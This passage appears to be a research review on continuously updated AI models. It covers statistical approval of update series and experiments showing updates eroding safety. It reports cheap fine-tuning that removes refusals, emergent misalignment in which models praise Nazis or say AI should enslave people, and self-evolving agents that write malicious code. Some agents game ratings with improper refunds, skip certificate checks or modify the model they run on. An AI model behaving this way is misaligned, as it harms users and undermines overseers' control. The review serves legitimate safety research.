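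AI progress may also come in large steps, whatever the release schedule. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects AI to make jumps in the next few years at least as large as those of the past three, while increasingly driving its own development. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also considers a future in which superintelligence spreads too fast for society to adapt in the normal way. If a model could improve greatly within a week, weekly updates would no longer be small steps.

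OpenAI's practice also differs from what Brockman proposed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that the company paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 to add stricter safeguards against hacking. In September it gave the model to approved business users first and planned a version with extra restrictions for paying ChatGPT users. Brockman called the model "qualitatively improved" and, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), a "generational leap". OpenAI widened access in stages, but each group of users still received a large upgrade.

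### Effects on competition

Companies may adopt continuous updating even if neither argument persuades them, because it could be very profitable. In *8 Predictions*, Patel expects the advantage of being ahead to grow once models learn mainly from deployment. The best model would attract the most users and the most demanding work, and learning from both would make it better still.

Cursor's experience with Composer gives some idea of what a company gains by learning from real use. Cursor explains that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, so training on real sessions removes a source of error. According to daily.dev, this training made users 2.28% more likely to keep the agent's edits and 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and it cut delays by 10.3%. These gains are useful but too small to put a company far ahead of its competitors. A broader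 model might gain more, since it has more left to learn, or less, if its earlier training already covers most of what its users do.

Patel also predicts that companies would release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it to the public. In a market where models learned from their users, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning, and a rival with a weaker model could release it earlier and catch up. Earlier releases could make AI safer or less safe. They would narrow the gap between the AI the public knows about and the AI that companies have, but developers would have a strong reason to cut testing short.

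Customers would find it harder to change supplier. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's. Once a model has spent months learning how an organisation works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, and Patel expects suppliers to charge accordingly. Businesses would anticipate this and try to avoid it, but they might have to choose between being tied to one supplier and doing without a model that keeps improving. AI companies could also offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, or withhold the best models from those who refuse.

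These effects depend on where the model stores what it learns. A customer can copy lessons stored in readable notes and give them to another company's model, but can't take away lessons stored in the weights of a model that the supplier owns. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer learning in the weights, whether or not it works better.

Separate weights would also suit large organisations better than individuals. A server is efficient when it answers many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that for DeepSeek V3, a large model, the most efficient number is above 2,400 at a time. A big company with its own version of a model could send that many requests, while a single user with a private version might need more than a hundred times as much computing for each answer. The estimate assumes that adding new knowledge requires changing all the weights. If a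 small add-on to a shared model were enough, individuals would be at much less of a disadvantage.

Patel also expects AI systems to become less alike. There are now fewer than five prominent ones, all trained on roughly the same data, and different experience would make them diverge. AI reviewers might then be less likely to share the blind spots of the systems they check. Human reviewers would also have more systems to test. Patel would prefer regular inspections to a single check before deployment, and doubts that the moment between training and deployment will stay distinct enough to regulate.

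### Forecasts and a small survey

Forecasters disagree widely about when models will learn on the job as people do. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor with six months in the job could understand a channel's audience and its owner's preferences as well as a human would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in December 2025 that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. That now looks too early, since Patel still described it in August as something in the future, and *Continual Learning Exam* showed in October that it is still difficult for agents.

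Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026 while writing their series on continual learning, and published the answers of nine people. The nine included staff of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, as well as several students and four anonymous respondents. Respondents rated their agreement or concern from 1 to 10 and gave forecasts as probabilities. Every question was optional, so some results are based on only six or seven answers.

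On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents thought it less than 50% likely that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of those five put it below 30%. Four of six thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AI systems would learn continually. The survey defined a transformative system as one that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all paid work by value. These results are compatible because a respondent could expect both developments to take more than three years.

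Eight of nine respondents expected agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected the early transformative ones to drift far from their original goals as a result. Everyone agreed that continual learning would give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training. Asked about safety benefits, some respondents said that minor faults in a model's behaviour would be cheaper to repair. One warned that continual learning would speed up public adoption and make AI companies more profitable, making a pause in development politically harder.

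A survey of nine people can show that informed researchers disagree, but not what researchers in general believe. If one of the five sceptics about the next three years had answered differently, the majority would have fallen from five of seven to four of seven. The seven were not a random sample of safety researchers, and even if they had been, the result would fit any true share of sceptics from about 29% to 96%. Subramani and colleagues call the survey fairly low-effort, and they changed their arguments substantially after running it. The survey's definition of continual learning also drew objections in two comments, because it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would leave out a model that writes skills for itself.

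The most detailed forecast of continuous updating is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2 in January 2027, a model that never really finishes training. Every day the company replaces the model's weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced. Much of the training consists of games, coding problems and research tasks. OpenBrain keeps the model for its own use because of its dangerous abilities. Kokotajlo has said he expects weekly additions to the training, then daily ones, with a growing share of the data coming from real work.

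AI 2027 warned that its forecasts became much less certain after 2026, and that events in 2027 might plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than it described. In July 2025, its central estimate for when AI would outperform the best human programmers moved a year and a half later.

According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor reported in March 2026 that it was updating Composer several times a day, ten months before Agent-2 appears in the scenario. But Composer is a specialised tool that learns from its users, whereas Agent-2 is a general model that learns mostly from exercises and from data that its earlier versions produced. The leading general models still reach the public as named releases, such as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

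Outsiders can learn little from public releases about how often companies update the models they use internally. One survey respondent suspected that internal AI systems already share much of what they learn through common code and skill files. If a company updated a model daily in private, as OpenBrain does, its staff would see the small steps that Brockman wanted the public to see, and everyone else would see all the changes at once.

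## Mathematical models of approving a series of updates

A company that updates a model every day makes hundreds of approval decisions a year, and a test good enough for one decision may not be good enough for hundreds. These illustrations use invented numbers to show the two ways errors can build up.

Suppose a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing a developer's test. If the developer submits 50 harmful candidates and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is a pessimistic case, since most candidates are probably harmless. If only five of the 50 were harmful, the chance of at least one passing would be about 23%.

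The second way does not depend on bad luck. Suppose the test is too coarse to detect a loss of half a percentage point. If each of 20 updates loses that much, the model loses ten points in total, although every update passed. Making the test stricter helps with the first problem, but the second remains as long as the developer compares each version only with the one before it.

### Bio-creep

Medical researchers had already encountered the second problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a chosen margin. *A victim of its own progress* explains that if researchers compare drug B with drug A, and then drug C with drug B, small losses can add up unnoticed across the series, which is called bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* adds that careless trials make it worse. If 10% of patients end up taking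 the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Researchers may also choose a wide margin to avoid the time and expense of a huge trial, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether bio-creep would also affect diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms. It had just proposed letting makers agree in advance on a procedure for later changes, an arrangement now known as a predetermined change control plan.

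In their model, the developer proposes a new version at each step, which may be better or worse than the last. An automatic policy then tests it on newly collected patient data and approves or rejects it. The software sorts patients into ill and healthy, and the policy measures its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies as ill) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy). An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one rises.

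That seemingly reasonable definition allows quality to decline over a series of updates. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

### Comparing with the original or with the latest version

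Feng and colleagues simulated several kinds of developer, running each simulation 50 times. One developer proposed trades like those above for 200 steps. Another proposed versions that improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of worsening and ten of improving. A third kept retraining the same model on a growing set of data, so most of its proposals were improvements. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved software.

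| Policy | Gradual decline: at the end | Alternating quality: at the end | Growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: never update | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Blind: approve everything | No better than chance | 71% | 92% |
| Baseline: compare with the original | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Reset: compare with the latest version | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| BAC: compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% | 83% |

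In the first simulation, when each update was compared with the latest version, an average of about nine updates passed and sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this, because small losses could not add up to take the software far below its starting point.

In the second simulation, the original was the worse version to compare updates with, because the software had improved by about ten points and a later version could lose nearly all of that and still beat the original. A bad approval means approving an update that is unacceptable compared with some version approved earlier. At the worst stage, the Baseline policy averaged 6.3 bad approvals within 15 steps.

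A developer therefore needs to compare each update with both a fixed reference, to limit how far performance can fall overall, and the latest version, to protect recent gains. The BAC policy (named after its "bad approval count") requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and it did well in both simulations. An AI company using this policy would have to keep old snapshots working so that it could run new tests on them. *A victim of its own progress* recommends a similar approach for drugs, with margins based at least partly on the original comparison with a placebo.

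### Error budgets

The BAC policy also limits how often errors happen, and in the simulations it kept the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each new test uses part of a budget of permitted error, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. A related policy, BABR, also frees more of the budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

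This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, since 0.2 errors every 15 steps allows nearly three errors over 200 steps. With an infinitely long window, the limit would cover the software's whole life, but the error budget would never recover, and the tests would become so strict that hardly any update could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot combine indefinite protection with fast approval of good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

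*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets an error budget for the whole life of a system. If the total is 5%, test number k may use 5%/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% limit holds even if the errors are related.

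An experiment applied this to a small program that calculates areas under curves, with 40 proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. When a quick screening test was the only check, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the lifetime budget, no run did, and the program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Simply confirming each change at the ordinary 5% level also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations than the lifetime budget.

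In further simulations, the lifetime budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference either way, and it also led to more real improvements being rejected. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from checking promising updates on fresh data, and the lifetime budget added little to that.

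The amount of fresh data needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that this many paired comparisons is enough:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the permitted chance of approving an update that doesn't improve the system, and β is the permitted chance of missing a real improvement. With α at 5% and β at 20%, about 7,200 comparisons are enough to confirm a five-point improvement. Confirming a half-point improvement takes about 720,000, though better tests may need fewer.

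This is a problem for the idea that small steps are easier to manage. If a model improves by nine points over 90 days in daily steps of a tenth of a point, the formula requires 8,100 times as many comparisons to test each step as to test the whole change once. The developer would do better to let the daily changes accumulate and then compare the result with a fixed earlier version, which amounts to a release gate. Statistical gates can also be too slow to use. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed one for an agent that edits its own instructions and tools, but left it out of the live coding trials for that reason.

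### Limits on how far a gated system can improve

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that scores each proposed change and passes those that look safe. Because some unsafe changes score as well as safe ones, the gate has to keep getting stricter to keep the total risk finite over an endless series of changes. Under most schedules for tightening it, only a finite number of safe changes ever pass, so progress eventually stops.

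In one example, the gate is allowed a total of one expected error over a million unsafe proposals. It would then pass at most about 87 out of a million safe ones, assuming that the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. If a better test separated them by four standard deviations, the maximum would be more than 200,000. Wu and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion, that a lifetime limit on errors doesn't by itself end improvement, but does if the strength of the evidence for each decision stays below a fixed ceiling while the limits tighten. A developer who can keep gathering stronger evidence may avoid the problem.

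In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a different limit for agents that rewrite their own instructions, code and tools while the core model stays fixed. Their rule allows a change only if its gain on tasks that used to fail exceeds the largest loss it might have caused on tasks that used to work. If a share Z of tasks fails, and performance on the others may change by an average of d, the gain in overall success must exceed (1 − Z)d.

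For example, suppose d is two points. When 20% of tasks fail, a change must repair more than 8% of the failures. When 5% fail, it must repair more than 38%. When only 1% fail, even repairing all of them would not be enough, so the rule can't approve any change. Better versions may still exist, but this method can't confirm them. Cai and colleagues show that a developer can go further by measuring the losses each candidate causes instead of assuming the largest permitted loss.

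### Certifying a region of weights

Requiring a proof that each update is safe avoids much of this trade-off, because an unsafe update can't have a sound proof of safety. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that certifies many possible updates at once. The method formalizes the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's idea of letting a model change by a limited amount from its tested state.

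The developer first chooses a property to preserve, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task. The method then gives every weight a lower and an upper limit, which define a box around the current weights. It passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to calculate the worst accuracy that any weights in the box could produce. An optimiser enlarges the box while trying to keep that worst case above the chosen level, and a final calculation confirms that it is. The developer can then train the model on anything, by any method, as long as they move any weight that leaves the box back to its nearest limit. The guarantee still holds after this training, so the developer doesn't need to test the old task again. If there are several old tasks, the weights must stay inside all of their boxes.

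The calculation uses a sample of test examples, so the developer needs a safety margin to extend the guarantee to new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula gives a margin, at 95% confidence, of 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000.

The experiments tested the method on small problems. A three-layer network learned handwritten digits two at a time, and a larger image network learned pairs of objects, with updates only to its final part. Other experiments trained simple classifiers for hate speech and for positive or negative opinions, using text representations from existing language models. The language models were not updated, so these experiments don't show that the method can certify updates to a whole chatbot.

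The certified minimum accuracy was often well above a trivial level, though lower than the updated models' actual accuracy. In one digit experiment, however, the box allowed so little change to the weights that the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, but a developer won't always know what the next update is for.

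Computing time was a smaller problem. Training on a pair of digit tasks took 43 seconds with certification and 16 seconds without. The calculated bounds become looser as networks grow deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change. Scrivens found a similar limit when testing another kind of proof on a small add-on to GPT-2, an early language model. The gate passed 35% of safe changes, but its guarantee depended on estimated constants. An unconditional guarantee was possible only for add-ons with up to 17,408 weights.

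### The cost of waiting

A review gate also delays good updates. Suppose improvements become ready at an even rate, the developer releases a new version every T days, and each review takes R days. On average an improvement waits half the interval for the next release to begin its review, and then waits for the review itself:

average delay = T/2 + R

With a 90-day cycle and a 14-day review, the average delay is 45 + 14 = 59 days. A weekly cycle with the same review would reduce it to 17.5 days, and a daily cycle to 14.5. Most of the reduction comes from moving to weekly releases. After that, only a faster review would shorten the delay much. Weekly releases with two-week reviews would require running two reviews at once.

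The simulation with growing data in Feng and colleagues shows the harm such delays can do. All the policies that allowed updates ended with sensitivity of about 95%, but the average over the whole period was 92% under the Blind policy, which approved every update immediately, and 83% under the BAC policy. Under BAC, more ill patients would have gone unidentified while better software waited for approval. The Blind policy did well because nearly all the proposed updates were good, but it was disastrous in the simulation with gradual decline.

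Delay costs more than an unreviewed error, on average, when

(1 − p) × b × D > p × c × H

where p is the chance that an update is harmful, b is the daily benefit of a good one, D is the delay, c is the share of harmful updates that review would catch, and H is the total harm a bad update does before someone withdraws it.

Suppose 5% of updates are harmful and review catches 80% of them. A 14-day review is then worthwhile only if a harmful update does more harm than a good update does good in about 330 days. For the full 59-day delay, the threshold is about 1,400 days. For an automatic test that takes one hour and catches the same share, it is about one day.

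A long review is therefore hard to justify for a minor change that the developer can quickly reverse. It is much easier to justify when an error could cause deaths or help someone build a weapon, because H is then enormous and rollback can't undo the harm. It is harder to justify for an urgent security fix, because users remain exposed until the fix is released.

### What these models assume

The 92% in the opening example depends on the test's errors being independent. If all 50 harmful updates shared one fault and the test was equally likely to miss it each time, they might all pass or all fail, and the chance of any getting through could be as low as 5%. Wu and colleagues' budget allows for such links between tests, but it can't help with harm that no individual test checks for. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that existing methods for approving changes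 to agents don't focus on how the changed parts interact. For example, one update might let an assistant read private files and another might let it send messages to strangers. Each could be safe alone, but together they would make it possible for the assistant to leak the files.

The models also need unbiased test data, and reusing the same data can introduce bias. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, learning only whether each one passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With each test at the 10% significance level, at least one inferior change passed in 75% of simulations. They measured quality as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, this appeared to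 have risen by at least 0.02 on the reused test data, but it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025.

Fresh data can also mislead if the world changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees against bio-creep hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. When Feng, Emerson and Simon made the relative quality of versions vary over time, software under the BAC policy ended with 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for software that never changed. An agent that learns in use may alter its own data. Sengupta warns that most classical guarantees no longer apply when a system produces its own training data and evaluator, though this doesn't prove that such a system will get worse.

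Finally, someone must be able to measure the property that matters. A test of average performance can show that a chatbot answers more questions correctly but miss a rare and serious failure. If 10,000 test conversations contain no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 300 serious failures a day.

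## Experiments on how updates alter safety and ability

Laboratory experiments show which kinds of update damage a model that was safe at release, how badly, and whether developers can repair the damage. Researchers often pick updates that they expect to cause trouble, so the results can't establish how often an update does harm, a figure required by the formulas for weighing review against delay.

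### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even if nothing in the new data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca and on Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

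After one pass of training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly damaged both models somewhat less. The system prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain the changes. In a deliberate attack, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20.

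The training settings mattered as well as the data. Larger adjustments to Llama's weights and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm, while extra passes through the same data didn't necessarily make things worse. The damage was greatest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

Both models are now obsolete, but the likely causes aren't specific to them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects researchers' proposed explanations. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the weights, so later training can easily disturb it. Models also tend to revert to what they learned during their earlier training on general text, which is much longer and outweighs safety training. If refusal depends on an answer's opening words, training on a dataset in which every answer starts by helping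 could weaken it, even if the dataset contains nothing harmful.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow, harmful task can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned one gave them 20% of the time, for example by praising Nazi ideas or saying that AI should enslave people. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

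These models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested them only with requests like those Qi and colleagues used might have approved them.

Betley and colleagues used three comparison groups to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The third and most informative group was trained on the same flawed code, but with the requests changed so that users asked for it, for instance to teach a class. These models didn't show the broad misbehaviour on the standard tests. The researchers conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

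Other groups have reproduced the effect by training models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and larger models were usually more affected. Most of this training data was at least partly synthetic. When one group used wrong answers written by people, the models became misaligned but also incoherent, so misalignment that a company causes by accident may be less coherent than in these experiments. Milder spillovers happen in commercial training, as when rewards for a "nerdy" personality made an OpenAI model talk more about goblins.

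Researchers disagree about why the effect is so broad. Several groups found patterns of activity inside the network that seem to correspond to a type of character, including one they labelled a toxic persona. Training on flawed code strengthens this pattern, which then affects answers about other topics. Suppressing such patterns substantially reduces the misbehaviour, which suggests that they help cause it.

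Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In 12 combinations of model and training data, they used the original model's internal representations to measure how close each test question was to the average training example. Answers to closer questions tended to be more misaligned, with an average correlation of −0.73. The researchers found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

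The disagreement affects how a developer should test an update. If training changes a model's general character, a fixed set of varied questions should reveal the problem. If the problem depends mostly on how closely a question resembles the training data, testers need new questions for every update, based on its training data.

### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change themselves while pursuing ordinary tasks. It compared changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

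To test the effect of changing the weights, they used models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving programming problems. All the models became less safe, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising the tasks it had failed. After this training, it stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

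The other changes did not alter the model's weights. For memory, a coding agent built on the Qwen3-Coder model, with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. For workflow, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the sequence of steps that let a second agent solve the most programming problems. The researchers then asked both agents for malicious code. As a simple remedy, they also tried telling the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

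| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced working malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced working malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best. A person reviewing it would probably have found nothing wrong, but the most thorough answer to a malicious request was often the most dangerous. In one case, the agent chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

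In the memory experiment, Shao and colleagues compared an agent that had its notes in the prompt with one that had no notes. This comparison can't show how much of the fall in refusals came from the lessons in the notes and how much came from filling the prompt with text about programming.

Another memory experiment gives better evidence that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from experience. A simulated customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that between those rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Regular tests would have caught this change, but a test at round 50 would have given no warning of it.

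In the tool experiments, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. This is a serious weakness, but it is unclear whether reuse made the agents any worse, because no comparison group started the second task from scratch. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best model refused to adopt such software only 7.3% of the time, although an explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%.

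### Self-written training notes and lost skills

The same methods can make models more capable. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a model writes its own training notes. The model reads a passage and lists what follows from it. SEAL trains a small add-on to the model's weights on that list, then tests the model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. It rewards the model for the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write notes that are good to train on.

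The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on SEAL's notes. SEAL's notes worked slightly better than notes written by GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose its own training exercises for visual puzzles. After it learned from rewards, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a model of this size could solve them with good training.

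SEAL's reward depends only on the new task, so it does not favour notes that protect older knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) identifies the resulting forgetting as a key limitation, because successive edits can overwrite what the model learned before. SEAL's gain on new passages therefore does not show what a model would still know after learning hundreds of them. *STABLE* adds a gate that measures the effect of each proposed edit, then accepts, scales down or rejects it. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that agents given access to training tools had changed the model they ran on.

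Systems that keep their weights fixed can also lose skills from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which agents edited a shared set of instructions as their tasks changed. Edits that suited the current tasks interfered with earlier tasks. Storing lessons separately and retrieving the relevant one limited the interference, but the agents had trouble when similar requests needed conflicting procedures. In other experiments, adding skills made it harder for an agent to find the right one.

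Ordinary software tests miss many such changes. In one study that Pu and colleagues cite, researchers revised a coding agent in ways that altered its behaviour. The tests that came with its code rejected 25.3% of these revisions. A compact set of tests designed to catch them rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected only 4% of revisions that left behaviour the same. Even the better tests therefore missed about two in five changes, though some of those may have been improvements.

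### Several updates in a row

An experiment with one update is weak evidence about a system that changes every week. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with about 5,000 examples of each, and measured safety after every step. Their safety score is the average of three tests, which cover refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

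The model's score began at 91.4. It fell to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after programming, 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after general science. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, with the score ending between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders.

A developer who tracked only the model's abilities would have missed this. After three updates, its score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 46.1 to 44.8, and its average on the three specialist subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7.

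The size of the decline is surprising, however. Even if the model had stopped refusing altogether, that alone would have lowered the average of the three tests by at most 33 points. The average fell by 66, so truthfulness, bias or both must also have become much worse. The training subjects don't obviously explain that, and Qi and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they trained the same model on a single harmless dataset. A steady decline is plausible, but the exact figures need replication.

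Later training on clean material doesn't always remove a fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with agents that rewrite their own instructions. Some practice tasks used websites with untrustworthy security certificates, so the agents added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions of the agents kept this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean exercises.

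### Tests of remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into each update. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 lowered the rate no further, and it stayed well above the model's original 5.5% with every mixture. Guo and colleagues used safety examples for a tenth of each training set and compared this with other remedies.

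| Training method | Safety after three updates | Safety after five | Specialist ability after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 91.4 | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| Limiting changes to weights that earlier tasks need | 52.1 | – | 59.4 |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Removing the part of each change that conflicts with safety training | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
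| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

Limiting changes to important weights did poorly because the method was designed to preserve skills rather than safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that research on continual learning has had the same focus. A method that identifies which weights matter for answering medical questions will not necessarily protect those that matter for refusing harmful requests.

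SafeAnchor looks for the latter directly. It uses 500 examples of good refusals and helpful answers to find the directions in which small changes to the weights most affect safe behaviour. If g is the change that training proposes and V contains those directions, the strict version of the method makes this change instead:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

The subtracted term is the part of g that lies along the protected directions, so the model learns only in the remaining ones. The full method relaxes this restriction where safety seems less concentrated. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it on safety examples if refusals have fallen more than 5% below their original rate.

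This comparison with the original model limits the total decline, as the Baseline policy did for diagnostic software. But most of the protection came from shaping the changes as the model learned, since the test and retraining raised the final safety score only from 83.7 to 85.2. SafeAnchor lowered specialist ability by 1.3 points and made each training step about 18% slower.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) reach a similar conclusion with another method. During training, they estimate how risky each update is and restrict it accordingly. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed aligned and remained competitive at their new tasks, so Goel and colleagues argue that the loss of ability comes from rigid training methods and isn't fundamental. Neither method offers a guarantee like that of certified updates.

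Retraining on good examples afterwards is less reliable. Shao and colleagues tried it on a model that had trained itself on programming problems. The model's share of safe responses to harmful requests rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still lower than before it trained itself.

Early results on emergent misalignment were much better. Betley and colleagues report that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples contained flawed code, and that a small amount of later training on good examples greatly reduced it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting the flawed examples and training on good ones afterwards partly hide the problem.

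GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% helpful conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but when the answers had to be formatted as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

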